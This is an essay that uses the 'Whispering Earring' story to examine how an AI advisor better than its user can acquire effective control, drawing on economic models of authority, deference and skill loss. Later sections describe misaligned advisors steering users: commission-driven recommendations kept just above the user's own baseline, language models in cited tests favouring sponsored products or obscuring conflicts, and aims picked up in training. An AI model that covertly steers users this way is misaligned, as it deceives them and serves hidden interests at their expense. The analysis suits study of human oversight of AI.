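# The Whispering Earring: can an AI advisor that is always better than you end up in control?

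## The story and how it came to be about AI

"The Whispering Earring" is a short story, well under two thousand words long, about a magical piece of jewellery whose advice is always better than what its wearer would have thought of alone. Scott Alexander (2012) published it on his LiveJournal blog on 3 October, in a post titled *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, and wrote it in the style of an old chronicle. The story has no computers in it, but readers now use it as a thought experiment about artificial intelligence because it isolates a question that chatbots have made practical: whether an advisor that gives no orders, and that anyone may ignore, can still end up deciding everything because ignoring it always means settling for a worse choice.

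### The plot

The earring, a small topaz on a gold wire, lies under a heap of gold in the treasure vaults of the city of Til Iosophrang, and the narrator explains how it got there. When someone first puts it on, it says, "Better for you if you take me off." The meaning of this warning is disputed. A wearer who ignores it never hears it again. The earring then offers advice, always in the form "Better for you if you...", at first only on major decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know the wearer, it also advises on bedtime and breakfast, and the breakfast it suggests is exactly what the wearer wanted without knowing it. Later it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, which correspond to single muscle movements, such as contracting the biceps about thirty-five percent of the way or articulating the letter p. The wearer finds this disconcerting for a while,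 but then their muscles start to respond to the clicks without any thought in between, the way a person jumps at a sudden shout.

The earring's wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large and happy families. A book in the story's world holds the histories of 274 wearers. None of them regretted following the earring's advice, and all who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

A sage named Kadmi Rachumion uncovers the problem when he visits the city and takes an interest in the earring. He confirms from records and living wearers that its first whisper is always the same. The priests who prepare the dead for burial eventually admit that the wearers' neocortexes, the outer layers of the brain that do most of a person's deliberate thinking, had wasted away, while the parts that govern reflexes had swollen. Kadmi then pierces his own ear, talks with the earring for two hours in three languages,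 takes it off, and recommends that the city lock it in the deepest part of the vaults, which it does. Alexander never reveals what Kadmi and the earring discussed. The story ends with another sage, who says people are lucky to be so foolish, because the little freedom they have would be of no use to them if they were wise. The sage adds that this is why an old book forbids travellers from ever taking the shortest path.

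### What the thought experiment stipulates

Most complaints about bad advice have no grip on the earring, because Alexander rules them out in advance. The argument rests on four stipulations:

1. The advice always beats the baseline, meaning what the wearer would have chosen without it.
2. The advice serves the wearer's own happiness and no foreign goal. If a half-hearted day's work and an evening of daydreams in bed would make her happiest, the earring recommends that.
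3. The earring never forces anyone.
4. The wearer can refuse at any time, by ignoring a whisper or by taking the earring off.

The fourth stipulation is the least secure. Wearers disobey in the records, and Kadmi takes the earring off after two hours, but the story shows nobody removing it after twenty years. Once the clicks move the muscles by reflex, it is hard to say what refusing would consist of, since the wearer no longer hears a suggestion and considers it. The second stipulation is also weak. In a Hacker News discussion of August 2025, which the site frontpage reproduces, the user tacitusarc objected that a person who loves cake and also wants to be in shape has two competing sets of desires. "What makes her happiest" then has no single answer for the earring to find.

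Two of Alexander's own sentences are also hard to reconcile. The earring "does not always give the best advice possible in a situation", and will not necessarily make its wearer King, but one paragraph later it "always tells you what will make you happiest". Under the first sentence, the advice only has to beat the baseline, which may be low, while under the second, no other advice could make the wearer happier. The two are closer if "best" refers to worldly results, since plenty of people would be miserable as King. Still, the argument depends on which sentence one takes as the rule.

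If the earring only guarantees advice better than the wearer's own judgement, a better option may still exist, and she may find it by practising or asking other people. Her judgement may also improve over time. The commenter pktechgirl raised this point the day after publication, asking whether the earring helps or hinders growth. If relying on the earring stops her judgement from improving, advice that beats it today may leave her worse off in the long run than her own mistakes would have. If the earring instead always gives the advice that will make her happiest, refusing it makes her less happy by definition, and anyone who still wants to refuse has to say that something else matters, most obviously deciding for oneself. The weaker guarantee is the one that applies to AI, because an advisor that always finds the best possible course is a fantasy, while reliably beating a tired person's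 first idea is a much more modest requirement.

None of the four stipulations mentions the brain, and one early commenter, ari_rahikkala, thought the story would be better without the atrophy. The commenter called a device that makes people brainless "trivially avoidable and therefore non-scary", and proposed Consequence Glasses instead. The glasses change how things seem rather than give advice. A swindler looks like a swindler, salad tastes amazing, and people who pitch bad career moves have annoying voices. The wearer sets a knob between 0 and 1. The higher she sets it, the easier the right decision becomes, but at every setting she feels that she is making up her own mind. The glasses are arguably more disturbing than the earring, because their wearer hears no advice she could disobey.

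The essayist Gwern altered a different part of the design in *The Diamond Earrings*. Wearers whisper commands to the earring as they put it on, and for one year it forces their bodies to carry them out, however much they beg for sleep. The athlete comes back lean and the scholar comes back with a text that no one can refute, and then they collapse and weep. Kadmi Rachumion also appears in this story, and leaves the diamonds on display for anybody to take. Gwern lists the themes as willpower and "Goodharting values", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The earring follows the exact words whispered to it, which may not match what the wearer wanted. Unlike Alexander's wearer, who can still refuse but gradually stops choosing anything, Gwern's wearer chooses the goal and then loses the power to refuse.

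### What the author said he meant

Alexander seems to have had neither AI nor gadgets in mind. In the 2025 discussion that frontpage reproduces, the user CoopaTroopa quoted a follow-up post in which Alexander denied that the parable was about technology that is not truly part of its user, a kind of dystopianism he disliked. He wrote, "It was about the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself." CoopaTroopa linked to an archive copy from 7 October 2012, so Alexander wrote the post within about four days of the story. A search did not find the archived original, so the wording here relies on CoopaTroopa's quotation. CoopaTroopa is unlikely to have invented it, because three other users in the thread either remembered the follow-up or discussed more of its contents.

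The stated intention fits the closing commentary, which treats foolishness as what gives people room to exercise their freedom. On this view, someone who always knew the best means to her ends would take the shortest path every time and have very little left to choose, whether the knowledge came from an earring or from her own head.

It fits the plot less well. The user kazinator pointed out that the earring has a voice and a mind separate from the wearer's, and that a person who reached equally good decisions by her own thinking would have a busier brain than before, not a wasted one. Scott Alexander's remarks on the night of publication also suggest a worry about replacement. When a reader said that it hardly mattered who was living such a successful life, Alexander asked whether that reader would swallow a parasitic worm that eats the brain, absorbs its goals and then lives about the same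 life, only better. Another user, AndrewDucker, thought the two themes were inseparable because technology is what gives ordinary people this sort of power. Kazinator's point seems stronger, because the atrophy only makes sense if the thinking has moved somewhere else. But people who cite the story as a warning about chatbots are relying on a kind of reading that its author set aside. The user ameliaquining observed that worries about present language models are mostly of the type he disclaimed.

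### From jewellery to software

Readers began comparing the earring to machines the day after publication, when a commenter, Douglas Scheinberg, noted that he could play better chess by asking a chess program for each move, but that this would be boring, or cheating, or both. One of the Hacker News readers recalled a much earlier story, Stanisław Lem's "Automatthew's Friend" (1964), in which a selfless and perfectly rational electronic companion sits in its owner's ear and recommends a quick suicide when his situation looks hopeless.

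AI advisors became more widely available in the 2020s. In the August 2025 thread, a podcaster said he had just used the earring as a metaphor for programmers who stop thinking while AI tools write the code. An essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 went further and described chatbots themselves as the first earrings on sale. Its author wrote that some chatbots flatter their users and that none can yet read a person's e-mail, health records and finances together, but that the most powerful ones inevitably will. The essay also outlined what would make an earring trustworthy.

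This is plausible as a forecast about products but wrong as a summary of the story. In the essay's version, the earring is really a parasite that does not help the wearer at all. It floods her with reward signals, hijacks her nervous system and turns her into a p-zombie, a being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Alexander did not write about reward signals. His closest phrase, "reinforcement and habit-formation", describes how the clicks come to move the muscles. The parasite appears only in his worm comparison in the comments. "P-zombie" was a commenter's word, and Alexander replied that he could not be certain it was wrong but would not expect it. The error matters because it turns the story into a warning about bad advisors, when Alexander was asking a harder question about a good one.

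In 2026 a writer with the pen name Dentosal applied the comparison to daily life with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Dentosal had used it as a diary and planner for a couple of months. Tasks that had waited for years were getting done, new habits stuck, and spending hours on video games became less appealing. Dentosal called Claude a merciful tyrant because it answered every confession of failure with either reassurance or one small task to do next. Dentosal acknowledges that the evidence is limited, since it covers one person over one spring, and Dentosal usually has a burst of energy from March to mid-May.

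Dentosal let Claude help with how to get started on things, but not with what to be interested in. Claude could comment on a choice between job offers but not make it, and Dentosal did not yet trust any such system to book a flight. The earring does the opposite, advising on major decisions first and on breakfast later. Handing over small decisions and keeping the large ones, as Dentosal did, looks safer, unless enough small decisions add up to a large one. Dentosal did not know whether the months with Claude were training or replacing the ability to run one's own life, and joked about asking Claude.

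By 2026 the comparison between the earring and AI was common enough to joke about and to attack. In a post of 11 April 2026, preserved in Super Punch's *scott alexander* (2026), the user QC joked that a tech company had at last built the earring from the classic post against building it. *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* (2026), a reply to Dentosal, sums up the usual moral as "do not hand your agency to a benevolent-seeming optimizer" and disputes it. It concedes that current language models, which are neither perfectly aligned nor guaranteed to be honest, are obviously not the earring.

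Even the earring's form has a counterpart in research. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes an assistant that speaks privately through its wearer's earbuds, supplying one to three words when, for instance, the wearer can't remember what something is called. Its designers instruct it to whisper only occasionally and to stay under the user's control. Alexander's earring says almost as little at first.

### Who has the right to decide, and who decides

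In most arguments about the earring, "control" has two meanings, which this report calls formal authority and effective control. An advisor here is an AI system that recommends what to do while a person or institution keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide. A patient has formal authority over her own operation because the surgeon needs her signature before he may cut. Effective control is the power to determine what actually happens, whoever holds that right. If the chairman of a tennis club signs every budget the treasurer gives him without reading it, the chairman has formal authority over the club's money, but the treasurer has effective control. The members may never notice, because no rule has changed and nobody has taken anything.

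Effective control passes to an advisor through deference, which means adopting a recommendation because of who gave it, without settling the question oneself. A driver who turns left because of a navigation app's instruction is deferring. A driver who looks at the traffic, concludes that left is the right way to go and makes the same turn is not. One who drives straight on has overridden the app. Gideon Nave, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, makes a related distinction in an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026). Someone using a calculator hands over the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning, whereas in what Nave and his colleague Shaw call cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it as her own without recognising that this has happened. Deference is broader, because people can defer knowingly and for good reasons, as most do with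 a pharmacist.

How good the advice is and whose ends it serves are separate questions. An aligned advisor aims at what the user values, like a friend who suggests the quiet restaurant because you hate noise. A misaligned advisor aims at least partly at something else, like a waiter who recommends the fish because the kitchen needs to get rid of it. The fish may still be excellent, and a misaligned advisor can also beat the baseline, perhaps for years, because misalignment concerns only the aim. Alignment in this sense also doesn't guarantee that the user's aims stay the same. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that a system which understands human intentions perfectly and tries to satisfy them may still develop a tendency to change them, if doing so is part of the most effective way to satisfy them.

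Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or correct what AI systems bring about. It is passive when people stop exercising control, as when a family leaves its heating to an AI controller for ten years, until nobody in the house knows how to set the boiler by hand. It is active when the system works against them, as it would if the controller reset the temperature every time somebody changed it. The earring is an example of passive loss of control, if it is an example of loss of control at all, because it lets Kadmi take it off and Alexander mentions no wearer it stopped from doing so.

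## How better advice turns into control

An advisor can end up deciding what a person does without lying to her, threatening her or limiting her right to refuse. Its advice only has to be better on the whole than her own judgement, and she has to act sensibly on that fact. The advisor can still make many mistakes, unlike the earring.

### The argument

1. The advice beats the baseline. Over many decisions, it turns out right more often than what the person would have chosen alone.
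2. The person learns this, from experience or from a record she trusts.
3. Each override therefore has an expected cost. If she rejects the advice without some special reason, she should expect to do worse.
4. A reasonable person who cares how things turn out therefore stops overriding, except where she has unusually good grounds.
5. Once she accepts nearly every recommendation, the advisor's output settles what happens. If the recommendation changes, her action changes with it, whereas a change in her own opinion makes no difference.

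She then has formal authority, and the advisor has effective control. The argument doesn't assume that the advisor deceives her, pressures her or has any aim of its own. It is hard to answer the argument by telling people to be more careful, because it is about people who are already careful.

### What an override costs

Suppose a used-car dealer has to judge whether each engine is sound, and half of them are. She is right 70% of the time, and an AI advisor that listens to the engine is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the advisor is no more likely to misjudge an engine when she does. Out of 100 cars, they both judge 63 correctly and both get 3 wrong. The advisor alone judges 27 correctly, and she alone judges 7 correctly.

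They therefore disagree about 34 cars, and the advisor is right about 27 of those, or 79%. If she always follows the advisor, she judges 90 cars correctly. Overriding it every time they disagree reduces that to 70.

Her opinion still has some value. When the advisor agrees with her, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%, so she can be more confident. But whether or not they agree, she does best by following the advisor's recommendation.

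To justify an override, she needs evidence beyond her usual impression. If p is her accuracy and q is the advisor's, that evidence has to favour her side by more than

q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) to 1,

which here is 0.27/0.07, or about 4 to 1. Say the advisor calls an engine sound, she thinks it is faulty, and she then spots fresh sealant around a gasket, which the advisor cannot hear. If fresh sealant is five times as common on faulty engines as on sound ones, she should override. If it is only three times as common, she should follow the advice. Against an advisor that is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 42 to 1, and few everyday clues are that strong.

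The 70% is an average, however, so she may be more accurate on some cars. By the same condition, she should override the advisor on a particular car only if she was more than 90% sure before she heard the advice. If she grew up repairing one make and is right about it 97% of the time, she should trust herself on those cars, provided the advisor does no better on them than on others. With the 99% advisor, she should defer even on that make. She can still sensibly override an advisor that is better than her on average, but less often as it improves.

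Assuming independent errors also favors her, because people and AI systems often rely on the same signs and so make the same mistakes. If both are wrong about 6 cars instead of 3, with their accuracies unchanged, they disagree about only 28 cars, and the advisor is right about 24 of them. She then needs evidence stronger than 6 to 1. Even if they never made the same mistake, the threshold would still be 3 to 1.

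People can also make worse decisions when they overlook the evidence they share with an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of what she knows, although both rest partly on the same information. For example, a doctor who doesn't realise that the AI has already used her patient's test results counts them twice. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse than they would be without it. A stronger AI and the person do better together than either does alone, but if the AI improves further, it does best without her. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually gives better results than collaboration if AI improves and people's use of it does not.

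Even a perfectly rational person can make worse decisions with an advisor, because the advice may lead her to stop gathering information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) proves that this can lower the average quality of her decisions when the world has three possible states, but not when it has only two, such as engine sound or engine faulty. In the paper's example, she must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition is low-risk, severe, or of a kind that makes the treatment harmful. The AI's signal may make her confident enough to skip further tests that she would otherwise have run, and that would have led her to a better decision.

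An advisor can therefore be informative without its advice beating the baseline. The argument applies only if the advisor's recommendations are better than what the person would have chosen after her own investigations, which is a stricter test than improving on her first impression.

### Why an intact veto falls out of use

The dealer can still at any time refuse the advice and buy a car the advisor warns against. But refusing is only worthwhile when she knows something the advice leaves out, and learning such things takes effort.

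Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a price on the effort. In their model a correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working the answer out oneself costs λ. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ/(γ + β),

where the two P's are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Suppose a correct judgement earns the dealer £100, a wrong one loses her £100, and a proper inspection takes £20 worth of her time. The last term is then 20/200, so she does best to accept an advisor that is up to ten percentage points less accurate than she is. Deference can thus be reasonable before the advice beats the baseline at all.

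The allowance for effort shrinks as the stakes grow, and somebody could also pay her to think. Holstein and colleagues calculate that the bias disappears if she gets a bonus of λ divided by her own accuracy for each correct answer she works out herself. For the dealer, that is about £29 per car. But the bonus only offsets her effort, so it gives her no reason to override an advisor that really is better.

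Written safeguards tend to focus on whether a person can refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, request further checks and actually override the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that reviewers need competence and time, and warns that routine approval without real scrutiny offers little protection. These conditions are sensible, but the dealer could meet all of them and still approve everything, because scrutiny rarely changes her answer and always takes her time and effort.

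### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled a general version of this problem for firms. They call effective control "real authority". In their model, a boss (the principal) holds the right to decide, and a subordinate (the agent) suggests what to do.

The boss and her subordinate face several projects that look identical at first. One is best for the boss and would earn her a profit B. One is best for the subordinate, perhaps because it helps his career. At least one is so bad for each of them that neither would pick a project without knowing more. By putting in effort, the boss has a probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has a probability e. If his preferred project goes ahead, her expected profit is αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his choice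 serves her.

The outcome depends on who has found out what:

- If the boss knows what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite and overrules him if necessary. She has both formal and real authority.
- If only the subordinate knows, she rubber-stamps his proposal, because αB is better than nothing and she might pick something worse herself. He has real authority.
- If neither knows, they do nothing.

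Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her effort. A little more checking is worth (1 − αe)B to her, since it helps only where he would have found nothing or proposed something worse for her. She stops when the next bit of checking would cost more than that. If he knows more or his interests are closer to hers, she stops sooner.

If, for example, B is 100 and her effort costs 50E², her best choice of E is 1 − αe. With α at 0.8 and e at 0.5, she informs herself 60% of the time, and he has real authority in 20% of cases. If α and e both rise to 0.95, she informs herself just under 10% of the time, and he has real authority in about 86% of cases. She has given up most of her control, but her payoff after costs has risen from 58 to about 91, and it would fall if she took that control back.

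Aghion and Tirole also show that a boss with many subordinates loses real authority, because attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others. Urgency has a similar effect, because she approves a subordinate's proposal without checking it if the decision can't wait and their interests are close enough. Someone who gets advice on forty small things a day has too much to check and too little time to check it.

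Much of the model fits an AI advisor. The user often knows less than the system, checking takes her time, and she will accept a proposal if she believes the system's aims are close enough to hers. Under the earring's stronger guarantee, α equals 1. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies the distinction to AI in companies and argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. The same could happen to one person, who can reject every option the advisor lists but may never hear of one it left out.

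The subordinate's motives fit an AI less well. He works less hard if his boss often overrules him, which gives her a reason to hold back, but overruling software doesn't discourage it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, therefore rebuilt the model with an AI that learns what the projects are worth at no extra cost. An employer owns the AI, and the remaining question is how hard a human employee still works.

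An employee puts in less effort as the AI gets more reliable, even if she has the right to decide. That right normally gives her an extra reason to investigate, since she can then choose what suits her. But if the AI's choice suits her perfectly, that reason disappears, and she puts in the same effort as she would if the AI had the right to decide. Athey and colleagues add that an employer may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or even one whose mistakes annoy the employee, to keep her from falling "asleep at the wheel".

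The assumption that fits AI advisors worst is that the boss knows α, which measures how closely her subordinate's interests match hers, and checks his work accordingly. A person using a commercial chatbot has to guess α. If she guesses too high, she will check too little, which matters most when the advisor has aims of its own.

The boss's complete loss of real authority also depends on the payoffs. Aghion and Tirole point out that it happens because the subordinate's proposals never leave her worse off than doing nothing, even when they are not her favourite. If one of the plausible projects would lose her money, and he can prove which, she can refuse to sign until he has ruled that one out. Her veto is then still useful even though she remains ignorant about the rest. A patient can similarly refuse a recommended drug until the advisor shows her, with a source she can verify, that it is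 safe with her other medicines.

A veto can have an effect even when nobody uses it. A subordinate who knows his boss will reject his favourite project may never propose it, so Aghion and Tirole warn that counting how often she overrules him understates her authority. An unused veto influences an AI advisor only if rejections, or the prospect of them, affect what it recommends. If they do not, a year without overrides is weak evidence of who is in charge, since the user may have been satisfied with the advice or may have stopped checking it.

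### The dependence loop

So far, the dealer's skill has been fixed at 70%. But she presumably keeps that skill by judging engines, so she loses practice each time she accepts the advisor's verdict without forming her own. If her accuracy slips, her next override is more likely to be wrong, so she overrides less. She then gets even less practice, and her accuracy slips again. The table shows how strong her evidence must be to justify an override at different levels of skill.

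| Her accuracy | Against a 90% advisor | Against a 99% advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.9 to 1 | 42 to 1 |
| 60% | 6 to 1 | 66 to 1 |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

In the static argument, she only moves from left to right and doesn't have to lose any skill, whereas the loop moves her down a column. If she stays at 70% for life while the advisor improves from 90% to 99%, the threshold rises from about 4 to 1 to about 42 to 1. Even if she improves to 80% over that time, it rises to about 25 to 1.

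The two call for different remedies. Regular practice could stop the loop, but even a dealer at her best is wrong in most of her disagreements with a better advisor. The loop also makes it harder to give up the advisor. Without the loop, she can switch the advisor off and go back to judging 70 cars in 100 correctly, but the loop makes her own judgment worse than it was before, and increasingly so the longer she waits.

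Several formal models describe this mechanism. In one, from *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an AI that never works gives a worker little useful output to learn from, and an AI that never fails gives her little practice at coping without it. Even if she stays fully engaged, the share of her skill gap that she closes in each period is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the AI works. That product is 0.25 when the AI works half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Once the AI works more than half the time, further improvement reduces both the need for her skill and her chances to maintain it.

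*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models how a person's skill and her reliance on AI change together. In the model, a boundary separates starting points that lead her to keep learning from those that lead her to settle into delegating and lose her skill. Two dealers with the same advisor could therefore end up very differently if one relied on it before she had learned the trade. The result holds under several changes to the model, including letting the person misjudge the AI's performance or learn from it, but the paper calls the model stylised and does not claim to predict anyone's behaviour.

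*The enrichment paradox* (2026) assumes three things: learning requires some existing ability, learning requires practice, and people forget what they don't use. From these it derives thresholds beyond which dependence becomes almost irreversible, because people with hardly any ability left have little to build on. It also predicts that occasional AI failures strengthen people's abilities, and that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of those abilities. The 20% figure comes from the model, not from data, and how quickly people forget has to be measured in real users. If they forget slowly, or if good advice teaches them something, the feedback loop between dependence and lost ability may be very weak.

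### Where the argument is weak

The argument assumes that the person learns how good the advisor is. This holds for engines, because a mechanic can open them up and see who was right. After ten disagreements, the dealer would expect the advisor to have been right about eight times, and she could check by counting. Someone choosing between two careers lives only one of them, so she never finds out which was better. She may trust the advisor about careers because it was right about engines, but that is a guess, and she could reasonably keep overriding it.

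People can also use advice for some decisions and not others. In *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to augment human abilities, Erler and Müller (2023) describe Theodore, who wants to invest his retirement savings without learning how to invest. They see nothing wrong with his leaving most of those decisions to a trusted advisor, human or artificial, and spending his time on something he finds more rewarding. Theodore does not seem to have lost control of his life by doing so.

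But the argument gives Theodore no reason to stop at his savings. If an advisor is also better than he is at choosing insurance, meals and schools, the same calculation applies to each. He has a reason to keep a decision for himself only if he values making it. Erler and Müller think this matters most in ethics, where a person who always deferred, and could only repeat the advisor's reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of himself. An anonymous reader of Scott's story gave the more modest example of someone who wants to solve a Sudoku himself and doesn't get what he wants by being told the digits.

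Valuing one's own decisions costs more as the stakes rise, though. Each time the dealer overrides the advice, she loses, on average, 59% of the difference between a right and a wrong judgement. Suppose she would pay £30 for the satisfaction of trusting herself. If a mistake makes a difference of £40, an override costs her about £24, so it is still worth it to her. If a mistake makes a difference of £2,000, an override costs about £1,200, and she will probably follow the advice. She would then decide for herself mainly when little is at stake, whereas most people take staying in charge to mean making the important decisions themselves.

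She could avoid this by setting a rule in advance. In the comments on Scott's story, gjm11 proposed wearing the earring only a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something without a plausible rationale. Such a rule limits how much the advisor can decide and leaves plenty of time for practice. It works only for someone who doesn't reconsider it, because on any morning without the earring, putting it on would improve the day.

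A person who leaves the means to an advisor may still choose the goals. The arithmetic depends on this, since an advisor can be right 90% of the time only if there is a goal to judge its advice against. But the more her goals leave open, the less choosing them protects her. "Get me to Leeds by noon" leaves the advisor a choice of trains, while "help me have a good life" leaves it nearly everything, including where she lives.

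The weakest step in the argument is from predictable obedience to control. Suppose a woman orders the same coffee every day, until the barista starts making it as soon as she walks in. He determines what she drinks, but he does not control her, because if she wanted tea she would say so and get it. An advisor that tracks her wishes closely enough may be no different. Her opinion about the best way to get what she wants would no longer affect her actions, but a change in what she wants would change the advice, and through it everything she does. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate has real authority whenever his boss approves his proposals without checking them. But if the two always prefer the same project, he never does anything she would not have chosen herself.

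This doesn't seem to be control by the advisor as long as the person taking the advice could notice and correct a mismatch. The woman in the café can taste her coffee, and the dealer hears from the mechanic. Someone who has taken an advisor's word on her career and friendships for ten years may have no comparable test, so she would have to go looking for a mismatch. Looking is worth (1 − αe)B, which is smallest when she believes the advisor knows nearly everything and wants what she wants. If that belief is true for years and then becomes false, she has no new reason to check and keeps following the advice.

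## What an advisor with aims of its own could do

So far the dealer has only needed to know how often her advisor is right. If the advisor has aims of its own, knowing that is not enough, because its advice can be better than her own judgement every time and still be much worse than the best advice she could have had.

### The steering margin

Suppose a man plans his holidays with an AI advisor whose maker earns commission from travel firms. The trip he would have booked on his own is worth 50 to him, and the best trip on the market is worth 100. The advisor recommends one worth 55.

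| Trip | Worth to him | Commission for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Lake cottage | 100 | £5 |
| City break | 75 | £20 |
| Beach resort | 55 | £60 |
| Cruise | 35 | £90 |

The beach resort earns the most commission of any trip that is at least as good as his own choice. He enjoys it 5 points more than the holiday he had in mind, so he has no reason to complain or to override the advice. But he would have enjoyed the cottage 45 points more than the resort, and nobody mentioned it. The same thing can happen with his phone contract and his dentist without the advice ever disappointing him.

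The steering margin is the distance between the baseline and the best available option, which here is 50 points. If after ten years of this he has forgotten how to plan a trip, and his own choice would be worth only 30, the margin would grow to 70 points. The advisor could then recommend the cruise, because its value of 35 is above his new baseline, even though it is worse than the trip he used to book without help.

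The earring's weaker guarantee leaves room for all of this, while under the stronger one the margin is zero.

The man's right to refuse gives him some protection, because it guarantees him whatever he could have managed alone. An advisor also needs to know a lot about him to use the whole margin. If it overestimates how much he likes beaches, it may recommend something worse than his own plan, and he might notice. To steer him without getting caught, it therefore has to leave some room for error, though less the better it knows him.

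### Where the aims come from

The travel advisor's aim comes from its vendor, the company that sells or runs it. Professional human advisors have long had such aims too. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite work by Anagol and colleagues on Indian life insurance, where agents on commission recommended policies that left the customer worse off whatever happened. They also cite tests by Wu and colleagues in which commercial incentives led language models to favour expensive sponsored products or obscure the conflict of interest. A software vendor can change the advice for every customer at once using one line of instructions, without having to win over a sales force.

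An advisor can also acquire an aim in training that nobody chose. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warned that a system trained on human feedback learns which responses are more likely to be rewarded, and so learns to model the people who give the rewards. If customers rate the travel advisor on the day they book, training may favour trips that sound wonderful over trips that people enjoy.

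An aim the vendor gave the advisor and one the advisor picked up by accident are hard to detect for different reasons. The vendor has a motive to hide its instruction, but the instruction exists in writing, so an employee can leak it and a court can demand to see it. The vendor would usually like to find an unwanted aim that arose by accident, but no document records it, and Armstrong points out that knowing a system's code doesn't help people who can't understand it.

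### Advice from an expert with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out economists' standard model of biased advice. A sender knows something that a receiver does not. He sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. She knows how his interests differ from hers, and he knows that she knows.

Suppose an investor wants to know what percentage of her savings to put into shares. Before she gets any advice, every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely to be right for her. Her adviser knows the right figure, but he earns more from shares, so he always wants her to go 10 points higher. For both of them, the harm from an error grows with the square of its size.

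If she took his figures at face value, he would say 50 when the right answer was 40. She knows this, so she would subtract 10. He would then say 60, she would have to subtract 20, and she would soon learn nothing from an exact figure.

He can still tell her something true by being vague. Suppose he says only "low" for figures below 30% or "high" for figures above it. She then invests the middle of the range he names, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". If the right figure is 25%, he would like her to invest 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he truthfully says "low". If the right figure is 45%, he would like her to invest 55%, which is closer to 65%, so he truthfully says "high". If the cutoff were anywhere other than 30%, he would sometimes gain by lying.

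In this version of the model, the adviser can credibly use n ranges only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1,

where b is his bias as a fraction of the scale, here 0.1. A bias of 10 points therefore allows two ranges. A bias of 5 points allows three, and a bias of 2 points allows five. Once the bias reaches 25 points, he can tell her nothing that she should believe. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes this form under much more general conditions, and that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such ranges exist and repaired it, but the theorem itself was correct.

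The investor discounts what she hears. When the adviser says "high", she invests 65%, although he would on average have liked 75%. Over many decisions her investments average 50%, exactly the right level, so his bias has not pushed her into shares overall, but it has made the advice less precise. Her typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 if he had said nothing and zero if he had told her the exact figure.

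She could also let him decide. He would then be 10 points too high every time, which is better for her than a typical error of 18. So a reasonable person may let an adviser decide even when she knows he is biased, because his bias harms her less than the vagueness it causes in his advice. Deimen and Szalay (2017) describe situations in which she should keep the decision. In their model, the adviser chooses what to learn. If he makes the decision, he learns only what he needs for his own favourite action, but if he has to convince her, he may gather information that is equally useful to both of them.

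### When the user cannot estimate the bias

The investor can correct for her adviser's bias because she knows he leans towards shares, and by how much. Someone using a commercial chatbot may know neither. If she thinks it is neutral when it leans 10 points towards shares, she follows its figure without correcting it, and the vendor gets what it wanted. If she suspects a bias that isn't there, she discards good information. If she is certain it is biased but thinks it could just as easily lean towards bonds, she doesn't know which way to correct.

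She won't necessarily find out from experience. The man with the travel advisor can learn over the years that its trips beat his own plans, but not how far they fall short of the cottage. He would see a long run of good holidays whether the advisor was honest or steering him.

Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, adapt Crawford and Sobel's model to AI financial advice and take out the conflict of interest. Their AI aims at what is good for the investor, but it is unsure what sort of investor she is. There is one best investment for people who should hold shares, θ₁, and another for people who should hold bonds, θ₀. The AI knows both. It puts a probability p̂ on her being a shares investor and recommends the blend

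p̂θ₁ + (1 − p̂)θ₀.

She puts a different probability, p, on the same thing, so she has to work back from the AI's blend to the one she wants. The loss from having to do this is

(p − p̂)² / (p̂² + (1 − p̂)²),

on a scale where each target has a variance of 1. If they agree about her, the loss is zero. If she is 80% sure that she should hold shares and the AI's figure is 50%, the loss is 0.18. If the AI's figure is 70%, it is about 0.02. The formula assumes that she knows what the AI believes about her, which a real user would have to guess.

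Huang and Ouyang also simulated such conversations with 500 investor profiles from an American survey of household finances. GPT-5 played both the investor and the advisor. The simulated investor's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 85.4 during the questions and answers, and the recommendation added only 1.6 points more. An advisor that could use the whole conversation produced better results (88.3) than one limited to the last exchange (83.5). No real investors took part, so the simulation mainly shows that the model's logic can work in a plausible setting.

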